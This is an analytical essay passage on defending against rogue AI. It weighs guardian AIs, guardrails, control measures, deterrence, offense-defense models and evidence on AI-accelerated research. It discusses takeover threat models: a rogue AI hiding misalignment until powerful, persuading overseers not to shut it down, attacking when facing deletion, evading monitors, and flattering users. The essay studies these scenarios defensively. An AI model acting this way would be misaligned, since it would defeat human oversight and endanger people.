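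A more basic limit is that a guardrail protects people only from agents whose owners install it. OpenAI could have installed one on its agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though nobody knows whether it would have caught the attack. A criminal running a stolen model would leave the guardrail out, and a government with a secret project might too. Scientist AI is therefore a good candidate for keeping a careful company's AI from going rogue, but it would do little about an AI that had already escaped from someone else.

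### Whether alignment has to come first

The main objection to a powerful guardian AI is that the argument for it is circular. An AI strong enough to defeat a dangerous AI would itself be dangerous if it had the wrong goals. So people would have to solve alignment before they could rely on a guardian, even though they wanted one in case alignment failed.

*Nanny AI* attributes a version of this objection to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that is reliably good for people. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment under *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), thought a Nanny seemed even harder to build, because its builders would face much the same problems and would also want it to carry out one specific wish.

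Goertzel found it wholly implausible that a Nanny AI would be harder to build than a Friendly AI. A Friendly AI has to keep its goals while it rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent. He would forbid the Nanny to improve itself quickly, so its goals would only have to stay the same in one moderately superhuman system. Some people feared that the Nanny would become a tyrant. He answered that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them.

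He has a point about self-improvement, but his argument assumes that programmers can write an AI's goals down explicitly, which is how he expected the first AGI to be built. He conceded that turning an AGI into a Nanny might be a more serious problem if its designers understood little about how it worked inside, as they might with a close copy of the human brain. Today's leading models seem closer to that case, since developers train them and then try to find out what they have learned. His claim that a Nanny would be the easier project is therefore weaker now than in 2011.

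Another reply is to build a narrower guardian. According to Arbital, the central question for limited AI is which pivotal act would make an AI that does only that act much safer to build. A commenter quoted in *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* supports this approach. The commenter would hide so much about physics and human biology from the AI that it could not model the world well enough to take over, and would use only the solutions that people could test or verify.

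Yudkowsky thinks no such act exists. He argues that if a weak, safe system were enough to stop every other AI project, people could probably do it already without one. He also expects useful abilities to carry over to unwanted tasks, just as a system that can drive red cars can drive blue ones. Whether he is right seems to depend on the task. An AI that only proves theorems needs no knowledge of biology, and people can check its proofs by machine, but according to Arbital there is no obvious way to save the world with it. A global police AI would need to understand power grids, laboratories and human deception, which is much of the knowledge it would need to take over.

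Scientist AI is the best answer to the circularity objection, because its designers would not have to give it good values. They would need accurate predictions and a definition of harm. A mathematical proof that the system lacked certain dangerous properties would further reduce how much people had to take on trust. But making a predictor honest is still a form of alignment, even if an easier one, and the predictor would fail to protect people when they most needed it if it misjudged the most dangerous actions.

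The theorems in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) imply that a Scientist AI cannot reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful agent. For example, a request could be written in a code that the agent can break and the Scientist AI cannot. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. The paper argues that this leaves little reason to use the untrusted agent, since the trusted system would be equally capable and probably cost about as much to run.

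One answer to this objection is that the guard and the agent do different jobs. A company may want an agent to run its warehouse for a month, which a system that only answers questions cannot do. Many companies will also build agents whatever safety researchers recommend, and a guard that misses some attacks is better than none. The objection is stronger against giving a very dangerous agent more freedom because a guard is watching it.

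The circularity objection shows that a guardian cannot replace alignment work, but not that a guardian would be useless. If one careful company aligned its AI in time, as Alexander's backup plan requires, its guardian might stop a reckless rival's rogue AI of similar ability.

### Ten guardians with the same flaw

If one guardian might fail, an obvious remedy is to build several. Suppose there are ten, each with a 10% chance of failing in a crisis, and any one of them could stop the attack alone. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is

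0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. Now suppose there is instead a 10% chance that all ten share a flaw that the attacker can exploit. All ten then fail about one time in ten. Building ninety more guardians with the same possible flaw would not help, but cutting the chance of a shared flaw to 1% would make the whole group ten times safer.

Demski noted that companies train their AIs in similar ways, so the AIs are likely to share flaws. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second instance of the Scientist AI to judge whether the first one's answer is safe to release. This could catch some problems, because the second instance is answering a different question. But both instances could lack the biological knowledge needed to recognize that a proposed experiment is dangerous.

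Independence has a cost too when each guardian is powerful. Suppose that when a guardian fails, it turns on people. If ten guardians each have a 10% chance of doing this independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Having one untrustworthy guardian AI out of ten may be acceptable if the other nine can contain it, as in Hendrycks's coalition. It would be a disaster if any one of them could seize control before the others reacted. Ten predictors would be much safer, because a faulty one would only give wrong answers.

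### Who would control the guardian

Even a perfectly aligned guardian might serve the wrong people. A government that could find and shut down every rogue AI could use the same surveillance and robots against its political opponents. Bengio warns that a few countries or companies might learn to make superintelligence safe for themselves and then use it to dominate everyone else. Scientist AI would reduce this danger but not remove it. Its owners would still have a very good adviser, and whoever defines "harm" could define it to include a protest or a rival's business.

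Goertzel considered whether the Nanny's developers might secretly program it to obey only them. He thought they would have good reason not to, since anyone who suspected that they had a secret password might capture and torture them for it. This is a poor safeguard, because the developers could not prove that no password existed, and once the Nanny worked it could protect them from kidnappers. His other suggestion, to develop the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process, is better, although it would probably take longer.

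A plan to build a guardian could also make the world more dangerous before the guardian exists. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues that if a lab intends to burn everyone's GPUs, other labs will fear that it may destroy the world by mistake, and they will race to act first. The lab would also need employees willing to violate other companies' property rights and other countries' borders. Their boss might worry that they would one day use an AI against him.

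Critch would rather have many states and companies make the change in stages. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One country might design the devices and others might install them on their own territory. In a comment, Yudkowsky asked who would run this network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer.

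Both men have a good point. Sharing the work among governments would make it harder for one group to seize power and would give rivals less reason to panic. But somebody would still have to decide when to fire. If the network checked a million computing sites a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would disable ten innocent sites daily, and some could be in a country that regarded this as an act of war.

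The network would also be an attractive target, because a rogue AI that took it over could use it to destroy the defenders' computers. Another commenter on Critch's post argued that engineers can already make some systems practically impossible to hack, such as computers that run unchangeable code and vote on each result. Someone replied that software for recognizing rogue AIs would have to process data from all over the world and be updated constantly, which would give an attacker many more ways in.

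### The cost of being careful

Like Dr. Good in Alexander's example, a guardian's builders would use part of their lead for safety work. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky predicts that even after one project succeeds, somebody else will build a deadly AGI "3 months or 2 years later". Suppose aligning the guardian takes nine months and deploying it worldwide takes another six. With a two-year lead, its builders would finish nine months before the rival's AI appeared, but with a three-month lead, that AI would be loose for a year before the guardian was ready. The guardian would then have to defeat an established opponent, which is probably much harder than preventing one from being built.

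A reader of Goertzel's essay similarly objected that several human-level AIs would probably appear at about the same time. This is a serious problem for the Nanny and most pivotal acts, because their builders would need a long lead, which the leading companies don't seem to have. A Leviathan depends less on one company's lead, but someone must still align enough of its members before the rogue AI appears.

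A Scientist AI guardrail could start on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues propose adapting existing language models in the short term, though these are not perfectly reliable. The guardrail would still put its users at a disadvantage. If checking an action takes as much computing as choosing it, a company with a guardrail can take only half as many actions as a competitor with the same computing power and no guardrail. Checking would also delay every action, which could matter a great deal in a fight between hacking systems. Requiring every company to install a guardrail would remove the commercial disadvantage among those that complied.

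## The objection that a superhuman adversary would defeat the defense

Even a completely trustworthy guardian AI might fail to protect people. The most common objection to defensive AI is that an adversary far more capable than humans would get past air filters, secure software and guardian AIs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known version of this objection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Max Harms, their colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says they mean the title literally and think everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, however quickly or slowly the AI improves. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs might not have to be smarter than people to defeat humanity. He estimated that whoever trained the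 first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

Both arguments depend on the advantages a rogue AI would have. These advantages are easier to judge one at a time, but the AI would not need all of them to defeat the defense, and a single large one might be enough.

Some people who are optimistic about AI accept most of this. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose review of the book Harms answers, put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%:

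0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

Bentham's Bulldog's five factors are his chances that people build a dangerously capable AI, that ordinary training fails to align it, that better methods also fail, that nobody shuts it down after a near miss, and that it can then defeat humanity. Harms objects that if the earlier stages happen, we should be much more pessimistic about the later ones, and that the list leaves out other routes to disaster. But even Bentham's Bulldog gives the AI an 80% chance of defeating humanity if it reaches the last stage. Nearly all his optimism comes from alignment and early warnings rather than defense.

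### Attacks nobody has thought of

Defenders can prepare only for attacks they can imagine. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of Aztec soldiers, who could not plan for Spanish guns because they did not know such weapons were possible. The blogger awestover supports protecting people from obvious dangers such as engineered viruses, but warns against taking much comfort in this, because those are the methods humans would try.

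A superhuman AI might find attacks that no human has thought of, which is a good reason to distrust any list of blocked attacks. But this does not show that an undiscovered attack exists for every defense, and an attacker who thinks of one still has to make it work. That can take a long time, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize in *AI as Normal Technology* (quoted at length in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*). AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to collect data on real roads, where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new scientific and social knowledge to require experiments too, often on people, and societies limit how fast anyone can run those. A rogue AI that had to hide its experiments would probably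 take even longer.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, answers that self-driving cars took so long because today's AI needs far more data than a person does. Teenagers, by comparison, learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The group argues that future AI may need much less data, which could shorten the delay a great deal. But even a brilliant biologist cannot find out what an unfamiliar molecule does in the human body just by thinking about it.

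The delay depends on whether the attacker can test its ideas on a computer. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of looking for a better way to break codes. Six mathematicians, at $20,000 a month each, might produce one promising idea a year for about $1.4 million. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Even if nearly all of them were useless, one success would be enough. A surprise attack on software is therefore much more plausible than one that depends on unknown biology or a new kind of machine.

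Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, argues that if aligned AI systems have far more computing power than misaligned ones, they will discover each dangerous technology first and leave people time to prepare. One of his critics replied that an early discovery may not help. Astronomers in 1825 could not have deflected an asteroid heading for Earth even if they had seen it coming, though deflecting one is possible in principle. Defenders would also have to succeed every time. If ten dangerous technologies arrive within a few years, and people have an independent 95% chance of surviving each one, their chance of surviving all ten is about 60%.

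### Choosing the time and the weakest point

A defender has to protect every hospital, power station and laboratory all the time, while an attacker can pick one and wait. Barak thinks people could still contain a superhuman adversary because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. With its present weapons it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated.

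Barak treats intelligence, to a first approximation, as something people can get from computing power. Governments keep order today because they and other peaceful institutions spend far more on policing and defense than criminals and terrorists spend on attacks. He expects a similar balance to hold if most of the world's computing power runs aligned AI. Defenders might need a larger advantage than they do now, since intelligence could help attackers more, but he doubts that the advantage needed would be infinite. For example, he expects that 5,000 biologists preparing defenses would have a good chance against 50 trying to cause as much harm as possible.

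His critic doubted even this would be enough against the worst biological threats, and thought the defenders might need well over 100 times the attackers' effort. Barak conceded that he was not an expert in biology. The two also disagreed about how much more effort a larger attack would take. Barak thought killing 99% of people might take ten times as much effort as killing 90%, whereas the critic guessed twice as much.

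A rogue AI might not need to kill everyone. Suppose it controls 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of what everyone else has. The survivors together are left with about 0.05% of the original total, half of what the AI has, so it could rebuild faster than they could.

The strongest general reply to the objection is still that defenders start with almost all the resources. A rogue AI therefore has to win early and by a wide margin, or gather resources unnoticed. Comparing a rogue AI to North Korea somewhat favors the defense, though, because North Korea's rulers want to stay alive and in power, so the threat of retaliation restrains them.

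### Acting faster than people decide

If a rogue AI thought 50 times as fast as a person, a government that spent a week in emergency meetings would give it the equivalent of almost a year to plan its next move. Building military equipment takes much longer. Generous and colleagues note that work on the first submarine of America's new Columbia class began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

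An AI that thinks fast still needs factories, as Davidson pointed out, and those take time to build. Defenders can also make some decisions in advance. A power company could let software disconnect a control room as soon as it detects certain changes, as a fuse cuts off a current. Such rules cause false alarms, and a clever attacker might set them off on purpose, but they let defenders respond without a week of meetings first.

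The protection these physical delays provide depends on what machinery the AI can already use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a person would commit a crime, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. If hospitals and armies remain this cautious, a rogue AI will find few important systems already under AI control.

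The AI Futures Project thinks this argument focuses on the most cautious users, although the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy a system. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. These examples show how quickly people will take an AI's advice. Letting an AI run a weapons factory is still some way beyond that, but the examples do suggest that caution is a poor safeguard, especially if two armies are competing.

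### A rogue AI inside the leading company

Barak's argument requires aligned AI to have most of the computing power, which might not hold if the most capable AI in the world goes rogue inside the company that built it. The company's other systems would then be either weaker models or copies with the same fault. The rogue AI might also have access to the company's security plans.

Barak's critics thought this was quite likely because careful companies, like Alexander's Dr. Good, tend to fall behind. Barak answered that companies have a commercial reason to fix misaligned AI, because people will not want to use it for important work. That incentive should help with faults that customers notice, but it would not help with an AI that hid its misalignment until it was powerful enough to act on it, because it would sell just as well until then.

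A company in this position still has some defenses, because it owns the buildings and the power supply and its staff can limit what each AI can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor favor this kind of control, including regular audits, monitoring and the old security principle of giving every program only the access it needs. Barak wants companies to spend a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power on safety research and monitoring, so that oversight grows with the AI.

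The AI Futures Project agrees that control could work on AI close to the human level and buy valuable time, but doubts that it would keep working much beyond that level. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence agency) and everyone else. A good password protects against everyone except Mossad. Intelligence agencies facing opponents that capable have excellent computer security, but they also work hard to ensure their staff are loyal. For an AI company, the equivalent of a loyal staff is an aligned AI. Control therefore answers the objection only until it fails, and after that the defense depends on alignment.

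### Winning over the people in charge

An off switch is useless if the AI persuades the people in charge not to press it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They think humans are already close to the best possible performance on such tasks, because so much of the outcome depends on chance.

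The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit of a skill should be at the human level. Professional pundits seemed to be the best forecasters until researchers identified "superforecasters" who did better, and combining many people's forecasts then improved on the best individuals. The Project accepts that forecasting may be nearer its limit than most skills. The evidence on persuasion is less reassuring. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time, far more often than human persuaders did. However, the study tested opinions, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about getting people to act against their own interests.

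That prediction also leaves out a case that is easier for the AI. An executive may already want to believe that keeping a suspicious-looking model running is in the company's interest, since the model earns money and rivals are close behind. The AI would only have to encourage that belief. Harms points out that GPT-4o began flattering users because OpenAI had trained it on human approval, which shows that a system can learn to tell people what they want to hear without any plan to seize power.

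One safeguard is to give several people the right to shut the system down, so that winning over one of them would achieve little. This safeguard is much weaker if they all depend on the same AI for their information.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters more than intelligence, and that people can keep power away from a very intelligent system. The AI Futures Project calls this distinction a distraction. It argues that even if people can't agree on whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, he was clearly cleverer than a tree shrew, and that this difference tells us a lot about what Mozart and the shrew could each do. Both points seem right. A brilliant person would have little power as a prisoner with no visitors and a great deal as an adviser to the president, and companies are building AI mainly to be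 an adviser or an employee.

### Whether threats would deter it

Governments prevent many attacks by threatening to retaliate. This works only if the adversary notices the threat, weighs the cost and changes its behavior. Generous and colleagues doubt that a powerful rogue AI would do so. An AI that could copy itself and secure its own computing power might have little to fear from sanctions, lawsuits or even military force. Governments also have to know whom to punish, and both cyberattacks and artificial plagues could be hard to trace.

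People could instead try to deter the AI by making failure likely, as Buterin hopes his defenses would. Suppose the AI values success at W, failure at F and leaving things as they are at S. If its chance of success is p, and it cares only about the average result, it attacks when

p × W + (1 − p) × F > S.

Let W be 100 and F be 0. An AI in a comfortable position, with S at 20, attacks only if its chance of success is above 20%. An AI that expects its developers to delete it, with S at 1, attacks if its chance is above 1%. Defenses that cut the chance of success from 30% to 10% would therefore deter the first AI but not the second. People could also raise S, for example by storing a suspect model instead of deleting it, but the AI would have to believe that they would do so.

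This kind of deterrence works even if nobody can trace the attack, because it does not depend on punishment. But it requires the AI to judge its chances well. Barak says the attackers at Pearl Harbor and on September 11 might have held back if they had predicted the consequences better, since the attacks mostly failed to advance their aims. If so, an early rogue AI with poor judgment could be harder to deter than a more capable one, though it would also be easier to defeat.

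Since deterrence may fail, Generous and colleagues recommend preparing for a rogue AI. They propose studying such systems on a computer isolated from all networks and keeping trained teams and equipment ready. They also note that developers currently train AI on public discussions of how to detect and stop rogue AI, which they compare to handing war plans to an enemy.

### Skill against resources in chess

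Chess offers a rare chance to measure how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. Players have Elo ratings, and a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d ÷ 400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player who is 400 points weaker expects 1 ÷ 11, or about 9% of the points. At 800 points weaker, it is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. The best chess programs are far enough above the best humans that nobody expects to beat them in an even game.

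A strong human player can beat a much stronger chess program if the program starts without one of its pieces. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 in a match where Komodo started every game without a knight. If Komodo would normally have been 900 rating points stronger, Smerdon could have expected to score about 0.6% in even games. He scored 83%, which is the expected score for a player rated 280 points above his opponent. On these assumptions the extra knight was worth almost 1,200 rating points to him, although six games are a small sample.

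Programs have since become much better at playing with a handicap. In fast games, versions of the chess program Leela trained for such games have beaten grandmasters after starting without a knight and strong players after starting without a queen. A grandmaster with plenty of time should still win easily with an extra queen. So a big enough advantage in resources can let a player beat a much more skillful opponent, but the advantage helps less when the weaker player has to hurry.

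War and politics differ from chess in ways that could help either people or a rogue AI. Both chess players see the whole board, nothing depends on luck, and a program can safely try out millions of positions before it moves. A general has none of these advantages, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to outclass humans in relatively few real-world tasks. But a rogue AI might do things that a chess program can't, such as inventing new weapons, persuading people to change sides, or attacking before anyone knows there is a conflict. People may also get only one chance to defeat it, while a chess player who loses can play again.

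War has no equivalent of Elo ratings, so we cannot use chess to estimate how much of an advantage defenders need. Chess does show that the smarter side does not always win, because the outcome depends on how much smarter it is and what each side starts with. The size of the capability gap is therefore the most important unknown in this part of the dispute.

### How long leaders stay ahead

AI companies have usually lost their leads fairly quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had no clear rival for about a year. Ho and colleagues found that by late 2025 the ten best models were only months apart. Open-weight models trail further behind.

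These comparisons mostly cover released models, but companies also have better ones that they have not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models whose training Anthropic completed between July and October 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far such models are ahead of a rival company's. Hospitals and power companies are certainly further behind, because they can use only what someone will sell them. The gap between the strongest AI and the AI that most defenders have is therefore wider than the gap between leading products.

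### AI that speeds up AI research

Past leads may be a poor guide to future ones if AI starts doing much of the work of improving AI. The company whose AI is best at research would then improve fastest and could keep pulling ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical, noting that the number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years without an obvious surge in new central ideas, and that researchers tend to cluster around popular topics. They expect AI's role in research to grow gradually. The AI Futures Project also expects gradual growth, but thinks it could be extremely fast.

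Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This was not evidence that AI was improving itself, because a better kind of model can speed up progress without AI doing the research.

Much of the other early evidence came from surveys. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported a survey in which the typical respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and had made them three times as fast. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its case about automated AI research, partly because it relied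 on a weak staff survey.

In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used code output to estimate how much AI coding tools help researchers. Anthropic had said that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that the tools had more than doubled what each researcher achieved, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and AI may well write longer code than people do.

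The best evidence so far comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the pace had risen 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as comparing one year's progress to roughly that of the previous two.

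METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this acceleration by increasing its training computing power faster than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, but called that number very uncertain. People were still running the research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

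Staff using the company's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The claim is nevertheless compatible with a much smaller increase for the company as a whole. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and does nothing for the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The overall speed rises by a factor of only

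1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.85.

For the same reason, even if AI made that half instantaneous, the work overall would go at most twice as fast. Progress would speed up much more only if AI also shortened the rest of the work.

METR looked for bottlenecks of this kind and saw no evidence of any that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times and was not confident in its answer. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so the real improvement could be smaller. The years used for comparison may also have been unusually slow.

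Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the removals by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. His explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. The assessment also covers only one company.

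A doubling is strong evidence against the view that AI would contribute little to AI research, but much weaker evidence that progress will run away. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that can fully develop its own successor less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

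### What a small or a large gap would imply

Faster progress makes any given delay more dangerous. The table shows how far ahead a leader is if a rival reaches each level of ability a fixed time after the leader does, measured by how long the same progress would have taken at the 2024–25 pace.

| Leader's pace | Rival 3 months behind | Rival 6 months behind | Rival 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
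| 1× | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| 2× (METR's estimate for Anthropic) | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 5× | 15 months | 2½ years | 5 years |
| 10× | 2½ years | 5 years | 10 years |

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether defenders could safely be six months behind. If AI progress runs at twice its old pace, a six-month delay amounts to a year of progress at the old pace, and at ten times the old pace it amounts to five years. Nobody knows how much a lag of a given size reduces the defenders' chances of winning, but a delay that was harmless in 2024 may be harmful later.

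If the defenders' AI is almost as good as the attacker's, the replies to Yudkowsky and Soares are fairly strong. Defenders can use their AI to search for the same weaknesses, and they have far more computers, factories and people. Like Smerdon, they could lose some ground to a better player and still win. The rogue AI would face a substantial chance of failure, so it might wait, which would give people more time to find it. Even Barak's critic thought people might win a war against a rogue AI substantially more capable than humans if they had AI they could trust.

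If the adversary is far more capable than the defenders, several of these replies fail together. Defenders could not recognize the most dangerous attacks, check the advice they were getting or tell how much the AI already controlled. Their greater resources would help only if they knew where to use them. The need to build and test things would still slow the attacker, but people could waste that time if they didn't notice what it was building or had agreed to build it themselves. Defenses against such an adversary would have to be in place beforehand and work without anyone understanding the attack, as an air filter does.

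The gap also depends on whose AI is defending. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028. If the leading companies all speed up at about the same rate, they may not pull far apart, and one company's AI might still be able to contain another's. But everyone who depends on older or cheaper models would fall further behind. A hospital could then be safe from a rogue AI only if a frontier company or a government with access to the newest models was willing to protect it.

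## Whether added intelligence helps attackers or defenders more

A hospital using last year's AI is at a disadvantage against an attacker using this year's. But even if both sides always had equally good AI, improvements in it could help one side more than the other. For example, a thief can use a tool that finds software flaws to break in, and the software's owner can use it to fix them. Which use matters more depends partly on how good the tool is.

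### When both sides improve together

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models covers the search for "zero days", software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. It predicts that growing investment by both sides helps attackers at low levels of investment and defenders at high levels.

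Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

100 × p × (1 − p).

| Each side's chance of finding a flaw (p) | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws among these that the defender missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 |
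| 0.99 | 99 | About 1 |

When p is 0.1, the attacker finds 10 flaws, and the defender has probably found only one of them. As both sides' tools improve from there, the number of usable flaws rises to a peak of 25. It then falls, as the defender finds so many flaws that few are left for the attacker to use.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An army can march around a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited that gap when it invaded in 1940.

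If AI helps attackers first and defenders later, people who expect a wave of hacking and people who expect much safer software could both be right, some years apart. A society can live through a bad decade of computer crime, but it may not survive the early phase if attackers can cause a catastrophe during it.

### What the model assumes

The numbers in the table apply only when both sides have equally good AI. If the defender finds and fixes 90 of the 100 flaws and the attacker can find every flaw, the attacker has 10 left to exploit. That is only one more than when both find 90%, so a somewhat better attacker gains little against a thorough defender. The attacker gains much more if some flaws are visible only to the smarter side. Suppose 20 of the 100 are too subtle for the defender's AI to recognize. Even if the defender fixed the other 80, the attacker could still exploit all 20, and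 running the defender's AI for longer would not help. This is the software version of Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the Aztecs and Spanish guns.

The model also assumes a fixed number of flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that companies keep adding features and hiring people, and that even a repair can introduce a new flaw. Suppose programmers add 20 flaws a month and defenders then remove 80% of all flaws. The number left at the end of each month settles at 5. If AI helps programmers write three times as much code with the same rate of mistakes, it settles at 15. To bring it back to 5, defensive AI would have to improve enough for defenders to remove about 92% of flaws each month.

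Finding a software flaw protects people only once someone repairs it. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Suppose the attacker and defender each find 90 of 100 flaws, but the defender repairs only 30 before the attacker strikes. The attacker can expect to have 63 usable flaws, compared with 9 if the defender had repaired all 90. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) says false reports of flaws can also delay repairs. A language model can write a convincing one in seconds, and an expert may need hours or days to review it. An attacker could overwhelm a program's maintainers with such reports, or trick them into accepting a repair that contains a new flaw. The same paper says defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run, although attackers can also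 manipulate the defending AI.

The model's assumption that the two searches are independent is too pessimistic about defense, because two sides using similar AI would probably find many of the same flaws. If each found half the flaws and their lists were identical, the attacker would have no usable flaws instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that overlap favors defenders. Defenders therefore have a good reason to search their own software with the models attackers are likely to use, but this would help much less against a rogue AI unlike any they have.

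More fundamentally, the model describes two sides doing more of what they already do. Garfinkel and Dafoe recognize that technology can also change how an existing kind of conflict works or create a new kind. Defenders who have nearly finished protecting themselves may then have to start again. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* gives the example of the Mohists of ancient China, who helped cities build better walls, which reduced the damage from invasions until attackers developed better siege weapons. A superhuman AI seems more likely than a human attacker to change the contest in this way, so the model is a better guide to AI-assisted crime than to a contest with a superhuman AI.

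### Defenses that attackers learn to evade

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw that the defender finds is no longer any use to the attacker. Much real security instead watches for suspicious behavior, and attackers can learn what it misses. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest of this kind, in which the attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and also makes the defender's AI less effective. In slightly simplified notation, the chance of a successful break-in at one point of entry is

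q = q₀h ÷ (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + e)),

where q₀ is the chance before anyone uses AI, h is how many times stronger AI makes the attack, and e is the effectiveness of the defender's AI.

Suppose q₀ is 20%. If only the defender adopts AI, with e at 3, the chance falls to about 6%. If the attacker then adopts AI that doubles the strength of its attacks and halves e to 1.5, the chance rises to about 17%. The defender is still slightly better off than before either side adopted AI, but has lost most of what it gained.

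The defender does worse with many points of entry to watch. If it spreads the same effort over ten points and e falls to 0.15 at each, the chance of a break-in at any one is about 30%, higher than before either side had AI. Bono finds that shared warnings can cancel this disadvantage, making the number of points irrelevant if everything the defender learns from an attack at one point helps it detect attacks at all the others. He suspects that companies will share too little, because most of the benefit goes to others, and will spend too much on private defenses that mainly divert attackers to other targets.

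The numbers in this example are invented, and Bono does not measure the real ones. But in his model, the more a defender relies on AI, the more an attacker gains by learning to evade it. Defenders therefore cannot count on reaching the safe end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve just by spending more.

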